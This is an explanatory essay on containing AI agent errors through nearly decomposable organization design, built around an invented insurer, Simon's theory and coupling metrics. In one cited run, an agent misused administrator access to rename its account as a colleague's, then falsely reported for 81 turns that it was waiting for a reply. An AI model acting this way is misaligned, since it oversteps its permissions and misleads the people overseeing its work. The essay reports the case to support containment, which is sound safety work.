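# Designing near-decomposable organizations so that AI agent failures stay contained

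## AI agents in organizations and how one error becomes many

A nearly decomposable organization is one whose parts interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with one another. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, and many large firms fit it at least roughly. Two claims assessors at an insurance company may talk all day but hear from the pricing department only once a quarter. A mistake in one department therefore has few routes into the others. Firms are now giving some of their work to AI agents, which also make mistakes and pass results along faster than people can read them. How well the division into departments contains those mistakes depends on where a firm puts its agents, what they are allowed to access or change, and how their work moves between departments.

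### What an AI agent is and what it can do in a firm

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how the agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. This loop separates an agent from a chatbot, which *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes as answering rather than acting. A program around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back in as new text. Words such as "plans" are shorthand for output that resembles a person's planning, and imply nothing about understanding or intent.

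An agent can do what its tools allow. The tools listed in *Detecting Shadow AI*, which covers agents that employees run without their firm's approval, are a command line, the file system, a browser and network services. An agent with a command line can run programs, and one with access to a customer database can look up or change records. Agents can also message other agents, and some spend money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Manus, a commercial agent that makes online purchases.

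Vendors already sell agents to insurers. In September, Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) covered a CLARA Analytics product for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. The company calls it "an end-to-end AI workforce", which describes its ambition more than the product's performance. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, observed in May that agents are increasingly part of mission-critical environments, when it published guidance on adopting agents with agencies from four other countries.

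Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found in mid-2026 that most organizations had several agents but seldom linked them on purpose. They had yet to see a firm deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. When agents did affect one another, it was often by accident, because two employees' assistants worked on the same document, calendar or codebase. The consultations covered only a selection of firms in a market that changes quickly, and products for connecting agents across departments do exist. Reid and colleagues mention an agent from the software company ServiceNow that coordinates specialized agents in different departments.

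### From a wrong output to a failure

A wrong answer from a language model does not harm a firm by itself. Engineers who study dependability distinguish faults, errors and failures, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to agents. A fault is the candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a departure from what the service should deliver. Suppose an insurer's claims agent misreads a policy and records the wrong maximum payout. The misreading is the fault, and the wrong number in the record is the error, which can sit there for weeks without doing harm. The failure occurs only when the insurer pays a customer too much or refuses money it owes.

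There is usually time to notice an error before it causes a failure. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way into the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents did not act on it in 88% of these cases. An agent or a checking tool noticed that something was wrong in 31% of all the runs, but none of the responses corrected the wrong state. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar result from 3,211 failed runs, in which failures of repair, verification and agreement mattered more than isolated first errors.

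Both studies examined only failed runs, so neither measures the share of errors that agents catch in time, which may be large. Wang and colleagues also used a language model for annotation, and nearly all their runs were general question-answering tests, which are very different from office work. Still, when an error did get through, evidence against it was usually present.

Some errors also change things outside the agent that made them. In another published run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent was using the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would not have changed the account name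 back. Such a reset would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the problem was a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the reset.

### An insurer with twenty agents

An invented insurer has four units, where a unit is a part of an organization with its own task, staff, data and systems. The claims unit decides what the insurer owes after a loss, payments sends the money, underwriting decides whom to insure and on what terms, and pricing sets the premium rates. Each unit runs five agents.

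Coupling is the degree to which a change or error in one part alters what happens in another. Claims and payments are strongly coupled, because payments needs an amount and a payee from claims, and claims needs to know what payments has already sent before it can settle the rest. *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, Lewis and Petit's study of networks such as power and water, calls a two-way relation like this an interdependency and analyses it as two separate dependencies. Underwriting and pricing are also interdependent, because underwriting applies the rates pricing sets, and pricing adjusts those rates to the customers underwriting accepts. Much less information passes between one pair and the other. Claims looks up the terms of policies that underwriting has issued and sends pricing a table of losses once a quarter.

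Units exchange work through an interface, which is the agreed channel and format for the exchange. A handoff occurs when one agent or person passes on an output and another builds on it, whether between units or within one. The format affects whether missing information is caught. Reid and colleagues give the example of a claims agent that sends the next agent a form instead of a paragraph of prose, with fields for the claim number, policy number, date, amount and supporting documents. The receiving software can reject a form with an empty field, whereas a paragraph that omits a detail still reads well, and the next agent may guess what is missing.

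Narrow interfaces can have a drawback: rigid boundaries between modules can hide the dependencies that remain, as Xing and Lin (2025) point out in a survey of agent reliability problems in *Looking Forward*. A firm that looks only at its official interfaces will miss some of these dependencies. Reid and colleagues define a link between two agents as any channel through which one affects the other, which includes a file that both can open.

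Twenty agents make 190 possible pairs. In 40 of them, both agents work in the same unit. Another 50 link claims to payments or underwriting to pricing, and the remaining 100 link agents in different halves of the company. If the insurer let every agent write to every other, more than half of the links would connect units that have little business with each other.

Blast radius is the share of an organization's work, data or customers that one failure can reach. Measured as a share of agents, an error's blast radius is 5% if it stays with the agent that made it, 25% if it can spread through claims, and 50% if it can also reach payments. This measure is crude because it counts all agents equally, and an agent that sends money can do more damage in a minute than one that drafts letters. But it shows the purpose of the structure, since a firm that cannot stop its agents from making errors may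 still be able to keep the blast radius at 25% instead of 100%.

The insurer governs all twenty agents. It sets their tasks and permissions and can switch any of them off, an arrangement that Reid and colleagues call singular governance. They distinguish it from settings in which several organizations share a set of rules, and from the open internet, where nobody is in charge. Governance is still singular if an outside vendor supplies the model, but not if a policyholder files a claim through a personal AI agent, because the insurer has no authority over that agent.

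The failures of these twenty agents are mostly mistakes, such as misreadings, omissions and fabricated details. An agent that tries to get past its limits is harder to contain, because it can probe a boundary in many places, whereas an error spreads only through the ordinary flow of work.

### Two ways for several units to fail at once

If claims and payments both go wrong in the same week, two explanations are possible. One is a cascade, in which one part's error becomes another part's input. LibreTexts' *Infrastructure Interdependencies*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a power failure that interrupts the water supply, which then harms farms. The other is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share something, without one causing another to fail. An earthquake that breaks bridges, pipelines and power lines on the same morning is a common-cause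 failure because the structures share the same ground.

Safety engineers distinguish common-cause failures from cascades. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a standard for the electronics in cars, defines a common-cause failure as one that results directly from a single event or root cause, and excludes cascades. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, uses a shorter definition: "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The two can combine because, as ISO notes, a cascade may itself be the root cause of a common-cause failure. This would happen at the insurer if an error spread from agent to agent until it corrupted a database that all four units read.

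When two units fail, the failure was a cascade if the second unit would have been fine with every link between them cut beforehand. If it would have failed anyway, the two failures had a common cause. A containment boundary limits what can pass from one part to another, so it works only against cascades.

Reid and colleagues point out that a firm can start many agents from one specification, so a single flaw appears identically in all of them. They see no analogue in a human workforce, which slightly overstates the difference, since employees also share manuals and spreadsheets. But two assessors with the same manual will seldom misread it in the same place every time, while two copies of one agent may well do so.

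### How far a wrong policy limit can travel

Suppose a home insurance policy covers the building up to $400,000 and the contents up to $40,000. A pipe bursts and ruins the furniture, and the policyholder claims $90,000 for contents. A claims agent reads the wrong line of the policy and records the contents limit as $400,000.

The first chance to stop the error comes inside claims, where a second agent checks the coverage. If that agent opens the policy, it finds $40,000 instead of the $400,000 in the claim record, and the error stops there after a little computing time. If it reads only the claim record, it compares $90,000 with $400,000 and approves the claim.

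Next, a payments agent receives a form with fields for the amount and the limit, and confirms that the amount is smaller. The check passes because both numbers come from the same record. The structured form would have caught a missing limit, but it can't detect a wrong one that fills its field correctly. To detect that, the payments agent would need a second source, such as the policy as underwriting issued it. Without one, the insurer pays $50,000 too much. Resetting the agents does not recover the money and may add to the loss, because Wang and colleagues note that in current systems a restored agent can repeat actions it has already carried out, including payments.

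Payments then reports back to claims that it has paid $90,000 within the limit, and a claims agent closes the file. Anyone who opens the file later will find a limit, an approval and a payment that all agree. These look like three separate pieces of evidence, but they all rest on the same misreading. When two units depend on each other, an error can return to the unit where it started and be mistaken for confirmation.

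Two units have failed on this claim, but the error barely affects the other two, pricing and underwriting. The overpayment reaches pricing at the end of the quarter as part of a single total. If contents losses for the quarter come to $20 million, the extra $50,000 raises them by 0.25% and has only a slight effect on next year's rates. The overpayment affects underwriting only through those rates, a relation that Lewis and Petit call a second-order dependency.

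That result depends on the claims agents having read-only access to the central policy record. Suppose they can also write to it, perhaps so that they can correct addresses. The agent then enters the $400,000 there too. At renewal, an underwriting agent reads the record and offers the customer ten times the old contents cover, and a pricing agent calculates a premium for it. The error has reached the other half of the company without being averaged away, through a channel that no one thought of as an interface. All four units now work from the wrong number, and the possible blast radius has grown from half of the agents to all of them.

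In another version of the story, the units have no links at all. The insurer has introduced a new policy form that prints the two limits in an unusual order, and all twenty agents run on the same model, which tends to misread it. Claims agents record wrong limits when customers report losses, and underwriting agents do the same when policies come up for renewal. The quarterly total offers less protection here too, because the same mistake on every claim under the new form adds up, while a single mistake would barely change the total. A manager who finds wrong limits in both units will probably look first for a message that carried the error between them, but neither unit sent the other anything.

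## Near-decomposability and what it shows about the spread of disturbances

When the hypothetical insurer overpaid a claim by $50,000, the mistake reached its pricing unit only at the end of the quarter, as 0.25% of a total. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) argues that the large parts of a complex system usually affect one another in this way, slowly and through totals. Its examples include molecules, organisms, economies and firms. The theory concerns disturbances that travel from part to part, so it applies to cascades but not to the confusing policy form, which misled two of the insurer's units separately.

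Simon starts from hierarchy, meaning a system of subsystems that have their own subsystems, down to some level the observer treats as elementary. An insurer, for example, contains units, which contain teams, which contain people and now agents. Simon makes one argument about how such a system survives interruptions and another about how a disturbance moves through it.

### Two watchmakers

Hora and Tempus, the watchmakers in Simon's parable, both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer. Hora first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger one, and then joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the assembly in hand. Each of his watches takes 111 assemblies: 100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch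 itself.

Suppose that each time Tempus or Hora adds a part, the chance of a call is p = 0.01. Tempus then finishes a watch without a call in about 43 of a million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes an assembly in about nine of ten (0.99¹⁰). Simon combines three ratios to estimate how much longer Tempus takes to make a watch. Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies, but Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per call (100 parts against 5) and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each success. Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounds to 4,000.

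This is about twice the true figure, because it counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and use ten. To find the exact average, let E(n) be the average number of parts a watchmaker must place to get n in a row without a call. Getting n − 1 in a row takes E(n − 1) placements, and the next part takes one more. With probability p, a call spoils that last placement and the work starts again. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p × E(n), which gives E(n) = (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01 when p is 0.01.

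- Tempus: E(1,000) ≈ 2.32 million placements per watch.
- Hora: 111 × E(10) ≈ 111 × 10.57 ≈ 1,174 placements per watch.

Tempus therefore takes about 1,970 times as long. Simon warned against taking the number seriously, and it depends heavily on p. With one call per 1,000 parts, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long by the same formula. With fewer than about one call per 5,000 parts, Tempus is faster, because Hora places 1,110 pieces per watch, counting finished subassemblies, while Tempus places 1,000. Stable subassemblies are worth the extra work only where interruptions are fairly common.

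Simon used the parable of the two watchmakers to explain why evolution produces hierarchies. Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, object that evolution has to search for designs that work, whereas both watchmakers already know how to build a watch. They think the parable does show that an assembly procedure with stable intermediate stages is robust. Their objection weakens the parable as an argument about evolution, but the parable is still relevant to a firm, which wants its structure to be robust when its agents fail.

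The parable also fits agents poorly because its failures are always visible. Tempus knows when a watch has failed, because the parts are lying on the bench. A claims agent that misreads a policy limit produces something more like a subassembly with a wrong gear inside, which holds together and goes into the watch. Hora's method limits the loss from a crashed job or a form that the software rejects, but it does nothing about an error that no one has noticed.

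### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's other example, heat spreading through a building, fits unnoticed errors better. The building's outside walls insulate perfectly. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

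Simon describes the building by a matrix, which lists for each pair of cubicles how fast heat flows between them per degree of difference. For a small building with two rooms, A and B, and two cubicles in each, the hourly rates might be these:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

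The large entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and the entries outside them are all small. Simon calls such a matrix nearly decomposable. He argues that in any system that has one, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

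Simon writes that in a firm "departmental boundaries play very much the same role as the walls". Most employees deal with only a few colleagues and superiors, partly because a person can hold only one conversation at a time. A matrix for the insurer's twenty agents would have two large blocks, one for claims and payments and one for underwriting and pricing, because the units in each pair depend heavily on each other. The organization chart shows four units, but only the boundary between the two pairs works like one of Simon's thick walls.

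Simon also thought that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though many real ones are. A firm that connected its agents wherever convenient would have no reason to expect near-decomposability. The economy, one of Simon's main examples, has an exception in household consumption, which is strongly linked to most industries. The insurer's central policy record would be a similar exception if agents from every unit could write to it.

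### What Simon and Ando proved

The two propositions rest on a theorem that Simon had published a year earlier with Albert Ando, a graduate student, in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961). The theorem shows that a nearly decomposable system behaves like two simpler systems combined. One is a set of independent subsystems, and the other has a single variable for each subsystem.

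Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, give a precise version for a system with two blocks. The theorem guarantees that, for any chosen error tolerance, there is a level of coupling above zero and a time T such that, if the links between the blocks are no stronger than that level, one can ignore them until T and still predict every value within the tolerance. Over longer periods, one can predict each block's total from the totals alone. After T, each individual value is close to a fixed share of its block's total.

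*Stochastic Data Clustering* (Meyer and Wessell, 2010) illustrates the stages with three small countries whose companies trade mostly at home. Domestic trade first brings each country to a temporary balance. The weaker trade across borders then slowly changes the size of each economy, while the proportions inside it stay about the same.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The system is linear with fixed rates, so a disturbance twice as large has exactly twice the effect. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, noted that the results were strictly known only for linear relations, although Fisher had just extended the main ones to a class of nonlinear systems.
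- Every element belongs to exactly one block.
- All the blocks settle internally before the links between them begin to matter.
- Within each block, the eigenvalues are distinct, in the restatement by Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*. Eigenvalues are the numbers that determine how quickly differences inside a block fade.

Fisher and Ando explain that the links between blocks must be weaker when the approximation has to be more accurate, so no fixed number separates weak links from strong ones. The limit on link strength can also depend on every rate inside the blocks, so Yu and colleagues conclude that nobody can apply the theorem without full knowledge of the system. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) tied the accuracy of the approximation to the maximum coupling between blocks and to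 properties of the blocks themselves. One strong link between two departments can therefore make the approximation inaccurate even if all the others are weak.

No firm meets these conditions exactly. Some agents work for two units, and the rates change whenever someone installs a new tool. Many effects in an office are also nonlinear. For example, a $90,000 claim passes a check whether the limit is $400,000 or $100,000, but fails if the limit is $80,000. The theorem therefore gives firms reason to expect delay and averaging but does not guarantee either.

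The idea can still work outside the strict conditions if the groups are chosen well. Yu and colleagues simulated a nonlinear power network made of three copies of a smaller network joined by a few extra lines. When they replaced one whole copy with a single averaged value, the rest of the network behaved almost as before. Doing the same to an arbitrary group of nodes made the simulation go badly wrong. For a firm, this suggests drawing boundaries around the agents that actually affect one another, which may not match the departments on the organization chart.

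### A shock of 40 degrees

The two-room building is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose all four cubicles start at the same temperature and a faulty heater suddenly raises A1 by 40 degrees, then switches off. The temperature difference between A1 and A2 halves about every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms takes about 17 hours to halve.

Let k be the rate of heat exchange between each pair of cubicles in different rooms, here 0.01 per hour. Each cubicle in B receives heat from two cubicles in A, so room B warms at 2k times the difference between the rooms' average temperatures, and room A cools at the same speed. The difference therefore shrinks at 4k times its current size. Room A starts at an average of 20 degrees and room B at zero, and both approach 10. After t hours, room B has risen by 10 × (1 − e^(−4kt)) degrees. The table gives the rise above the starting temperature,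 and its last column is for cross-links ten times as strong.

| Hours after the shock | A1 | A2 | Room B | Room B, links ten times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 18.9 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| 25 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

After two hours, A1 and A2 are almost the same temperature and room B has hardly changed, as Simon's short-run proposition predicts. But room B ends up 10 degrees warmer whether the links are weak or strong, so the thick wall delays the heat without reducing how much eventually arrives.

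In this building, all the cross-links are equal, so room B warms by the same amount whichever cubicle in room A the heater warmed. Suppose instead that all the heat between the rooms passes through a single gap between A1 and B1, with a rate of 0.04, the sum of the four old links. After two hours, the average temperature in room B has risen by 0.94 degrees if the heater warmed A1, next to the gap, and by 0.58 if it warmed A2. After 25 hours, the figures are 6.3 and 6.2. By then, room B's average temperature depends almost entirely on the total heat in room A and very little on where that heat started, as the long-run proposition predicts. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same effect in a matrix, where all the rows within a block become nearly identical after a few steps.

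### Using the delay

A delay in the spread of a disturbance contains it only if someone intervenes during the delay. Suppose a technician cools room A back to its original temperature after two hours. Room B has already warmed by 0.8 degrees, and that heat then spreads through the building, which settles about 0.4 degrees too warm. If the technician comes after 25 hours, the building settles 3.2 degrees too warm, and if nobody comes, it settles 10 degrees too warm.

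Weaker links leave more time to stop a disturbance before it spreads. To keep room B from warming by more than one degree, the technician must act within about 2.6 hours with the weak links, or within 16 minutes with links ten times as strong. Similarly, a firm that weakens the links between two units tenfold has ten times as long to find an error, but this doesn't help if it checks only once a month and the error still crosses in a week.

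At the insurer, the pricing unit learns about claims once a quarter, so the claims unit has weeks to find an overpayment before it affects anyone's premium. If a new agent sent pricing an update every hour, the claims unit would lose most of that time, even if each update contained only a total. Time alone may not be enough either, since the agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs seldom acted on the warnings they had.

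Averaging makes a disturbance harder to detect outside the room where it began. Anyone in room A would notice a cubicle that is 40 degrees too warm, but a rise of 0.8 degrees in room B could have many causes. Similarly, a claims assessor can check the payment against the policy, while a pricing analyst sees only a slightly higher total. It is therefore best to look for an error in the unit where it began, before it spreads.

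The building also looks safer than a firm because heat weakens as it spreads. The total amount of heat stays the same, so the 40 degrees in A1 can become at most 10 degrees in each of four cubicles. A wrong number does not weaken when an agent copies it. A quarterly total dilutes one overpayment, but an individual record carries the whole error to every unit that receives a copy. Whether a link averages out a disturbance depends on what passes through it, so weak coupling alone does not ensure that it will.

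### A credential used once a year

Administrator credentials are a harder case for the theory. These are passwords or keys that let their holder change almost anything in a system. Suppose a claims agent holds one for the central policy database and uses it once a year to archive expired policies. For the rest of the year, the agent can only read the database.

*Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) defines near-decomposability by rates of interaction. The claims agents may exchange thousands of messages a day, so a credential that one of them uses once a year to archive policies counts as a negligible link to other units. But if the agent archives the wrong policies, underwriting and pricing can within minutes lose records they need. The units are then not independent even in the short run. The effect also depends on exactly which policies the agent removed, so it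 is not an aggregate one.

A change to the building shows why a low average rate is misleading. The two rooms now have perfect walls and a door between them that someone opens for one hour a year. While it is open, each pair of cubicles in different rooms exchanges heat at 10 per hour. Averaged over the 8,760 hours of the year, the rate is about 0.001 per hour, roughly a tenth of the rate through the leaky walls. But if the door opens when room A is 20 degrees warmer than room B, room B warms by 9.8 degrees in six minutes, which took 100 hours through the leaky walls.

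This case doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes fixed rates that are small at every moment, because the door violates that assumption. But it does show that rare contact doesn't guarantee small effects. Watson and Pollack warn against that inference because one part of a system can react strongly to a small change in another, even when few connections join them. In their example, a network of genes that switch between high and low activity, links are stronger within modules than between them, yet a module's most stable state depends strongly on the state of the rest of the network.

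A defender of Simon could reply that the credential is a strong link, so the insurer was never nearly decomposable. This is correct if the matrix records how much one part can change another, as the heat-flow rates do. But Simon also proposes finding the groups in a society by how often people interact, and frequency is easier to count in a firm. Anyone who uses frequency has to check separately what effects the rarest links could have. The credential also leaves almost no time to notice a mistake, so the insurer would have to restrict beforehand what the agent can do with it.

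### Separation, command and modularity

Near-decomposability is easy to confuse with three other ideas. One is full separation, in which every entry outside the blocks is zero. Room B would never warm up, and the insurer's pricing unit would never learn what the claims unit had paid. A firm can separate some of its agents completely, but units that do business with one another need some link, and even a weak link lets disturbances through over time. *Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence*, a short note on organization research, makes the similar point that designers try to split a system into independent modules but always leave some interdependence.

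A chain of command is neither necessary nor sufficient for near-decomposability. Simon uses "formal hierarchy" for a system in which each part has a boss, and adds that in human organizations it exists only on paper, because people also deal with one another outside the lines of authority. Suppose each of the insurer's units had a supervising agent that instructed the other four, and all twenty agents edited the same policy file. The organization chart would be a tree, but a mistake by any agent could reach all the others through the file. The cubicles in Simon's building have no boss, yet the building is nearly decomposable.

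Modularity is the hardest of the three terms to define because writers use it differently. The note on organization research equates it with full or almost full separation. Watson and Pollack define a module as a part that hides its internal complexity behind a simple interface, and it may still depend heavily on other parts. A car engine is a module in this sense, although the car cannot move without it. The insurer's claims unit is also a module, because its form hides everything that happened inside claims. A simple interface like this form makes a link easier to check but doesn't weaken it, and payments still relies completely on the amount written in the form.

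The difference matters for current proposals to organize agents on Simon's principles. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares an agent's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once, with a human decision-maker's limited attention and memory. From this it concludes that the way to make a group of agents reliable is to design the organization, including who sees what, rather than to train each agent better. However, limiting what each agent sees does not by itself make the agents weakly coupled. Ten agents in a line, each seeing only the previous one's output, have very narrow views and simple interfaces, but each depends entirely on the agent before it. An error by the first can reach the last as quickly as the agents can work.

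## Measuring coupling in a firm and in its software

To draw boundaries in the right places, a firm has to find out which of its parts affect one another, but its organization chart shows only who reports to whom. Engineers who design complicated products have the same problem with components, and their methods for finding which components belong together also work for a firm.

### From a table of dependencies to a percentage

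A design structure matrix is a table of which part depends on which. Each part has a row and a column, and a mark means that the part in that row depends on the part in that column. To build one for the insurer, an analyst would list what each unit reads and who writes it, using permissions, logs and interviews with staff. If the analyst counts only the daily exchange of work, the table has four marks:

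| | Claims | Payments | Underwriting | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims** | – | X | | |
| **Payments** | X | – | | |
| **Underwriting** | | | – | X |
| **Pricing** | | | X | – |

In a larger table, the analyst can reorder the rows and columns until parts that depend on each other are side by side. The marks then form blocks along the diagonal, as in Simon's matrix, and the edges of the blocks mark the real boundaries.

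A mark records a direct dependency, but an error can also travel through several parts. In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) find the indirect dependencies by matrix multiplication. Let M be the table with 1 for each mark and 0 elsewhere. An entry of M² is above zero if a route of two steps joins the two parts, an entry of M³ if a route of three steps does, and so on. The visibility matrix V has a 1 wherever a route of any length exists. It also has a 1 in every diagonal cell, because MacCormack and colleagues count each part as depending on itself.

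The propagation cost of a system with N parts is the number of ones in V divided by N². This is the share of ordered pairs of parts, including each part paired with itself, in which a change to the first can reach the second. Because the pairs are ordered, a route from claims to pricing counts separately from a route back.

Ten agents in a line, each building on the previous one's output, have nine direct links. But the first agent can affect all ten, including itself, the second can affect nine, and so on down to the last, which affects only itself. That adds up to 55 of the 100 possible pairs, a propagation cost of 55%. Adding one link from the last agent back to the first lets every agent affect every other and raises the propagation cost to 100%.

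At the insurer, each unit can reach itself and its partner, so 8 of 16 pairs are reachable, or 50%. That is also the average blast radius, as a share of units, of an error that starts in a randomly chosen unit and spreads as far as it can. Suppose the insurer adds an agent that reads and writes in both claims and underwriting, perhaps to answer customers' questions about their policies. The agent belongs to neither unit, so it gets its own row and column. An error in any of the five parts can now reach all the others, and the propagation cost rises to 25 of 25, or 100%.

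The result depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent could read in both units but write in neither, errors could reach it but go no further, and the figure would be 13 of 25, or 52%. If it could read in underwriting and write in claims, errors could cross only from underwriting to claims, and the figure would be 17 of 25, or 68%.

### Weak links count in full

The 50% figure excludes the insurer's two weaker links, which are the quarterly table that claims sends to pricing and the lookups that claims makes in underwriting's policies. With the quarterly table included, an error in claims or payments can reach pricing and, through it, underwriting, so the propagation cost rises to 75%. Including the lookups as well raises it to 100%, so by the strict definition the insurer was already at 100% before it introduced the new agent, although a single overpayment has almost no effect on the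 quarterly table.

The same problem arises in Simon's building, where some heat flows between every pair of cubicles, so the propagation cost is 100% whether the walls between the rooms are thick or missing. Propagation cost measures only whether links exist, not how strong they are, and near-decomposability depends on their strength.

One remedy is to calculate the figure twice, first with only the strong links and then with all of them. For the insurer without the new agent, the results are 50% and 100%. For a firm in which every agent could freely rewrite every other agent's records, both would be 100%. Someone still has to decide which links are strong. A rare but powerful link, such as the administrator credential that a claims agent used once a year, should be counted in full.

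The percentage can also fall without any improvement in containment. MacCormack and colleagues note that in every codebase they had analysed, propagation cost stayed constant or declined as the system grew. If twenty agents can all affect one another and the firm adds twenty more with no links, propagation cost drops from 100% to about 26%, but an error in one of the original agents can still reach the other nineteen. A firm that tracks propagation cost over time should therefore also record how many parts one error can reach.

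### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal links

The sociologist James Thompson proposed a simpler way to sort links in *Organizations in Action* (1967), based on how work moves between units:

- **Pooled interdependence:** units draw on a common resource but pass no work to each other. All four of the insurer's units are interdependent in this way if their agents run on the same model.
- **Sequential interdependence:** one unit's output is another's input, and nothing comes back. The quarterly table from claims to pricing is an example.
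- **Reciprocal interdependence:** work passes in both directions, as it does between claims and payments.

Each type of interdependence allows a different kind of failure. A sequential link can carry a cascade in one direction. A reciprocal link can also return an error to the unit that made it, as happened with the overpaid claim. Pooled interdependence allows common-cause failures.

A matrix that lists only units does not show pooled links. To include them, the analyst has to give each shared resource its own row and column. The column for the insurer's central policy record would then have a mark for every unit that reads it. If claims agents can also write to the record, its row gets a mark under claims, and failures can cascade through the record.

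Thompson also had a rule for forming groups, which *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) summarizes. An organization should put reciprocally interdependent tasks in a common group. When there are too many links for that, it should rank them, group the most interdependent people first, and then combine those groups into larger ones. At the insurer, this rule first produces the same two pairs as the matrix, then joins them.

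### Does software copy the organization that builds it?

Much of a firm's coupling is in its software, which may not follow the boundaries between its departments. In 1968 the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued in the computing magazine *Datamation* that any organization will produce "a design whose structure is a copy of the organization's communication structure". The *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because it had not proved its thesis. Fred Brooks later named the idea Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

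Two components rarely work together by luck. Their designers must have agreed on an interface, so a working link between components is evidence that they communicated. If the designers never communicated, the components may still depend on each other in a way nobody has noticed, and the system may break down as a result.

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin first measured such structures in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006). They mapped the dependencies in the Linux operating system, which an open-source community had written, and in the web browser Mozilla, which came from a commercial firm. They then followed Mozilla through a redesign. According to Colfer and Baldwin, open-source developers had rejected its code as too complex, and a team at the software company Netscape then made it more modular without changing what it did. A firm can therefore change the coupling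 in its software on purpose. But an operating system and a browser do different jobs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the organization.

For that reason, the 2012 study compared products that do the same job. One product in each pair came from a large open-source community whose members worked in many places and had no formal boss. The other came from a small, closely knit team, usually in a company. A mark in the matrix meant that a function in one source file called a function in another. The propagation costs were:

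| Type of product | Open-source community | Closely knit team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

Solaris was much larger than Linux, so MacCormack and colleagues also compared XNU with a version of Linux of similar size. For Solaris, the percentage means that a change to one file could affect more than 2,400 others on average.

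The spreadsheets show that counting direct links is not enough to measure coupling. The open-source spreadsheet had more direct links for its size than the other, 1.6% of the possible number against 1.4%, but less than half the propagation cost, because its links formed fewer long routes.

The difference is in the same direction for all five types of product, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But the sample is small, and its open-source projects are all large and successful. Where a company's code was secret, the researchers used substitutes, such as the first open release of a formerly commercial product. The two kinds of organization also differ in more than how people communicate. For instance, volunteers may avoid projects with tangled code, so that only modular ones grow large.

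### How often the boundaries match

The mirroring hypothesis is the more general claim that links between people match the technical dependencies in their work. The cause can run in either direction. Thompson thought organizations should group people by their tasks, while Conway thought the groups shape the design. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of the hypothesis. Of the 50 that measured how well the two structures matched in firms and industries, 35 found a strong match, 11 a partial match and four no match.

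In open collaborative projects, by contrast, ten of 18 studies found no match. This is compatible with the low propagation costs of open-source software, because a product can have few long routes between its parts, as open-source products often do, while the same contributors work on many of those parts. They can do so without talking to each other because they can see in the shared code what others have done. Mapping only their messages would therefore miss most of the coordination.

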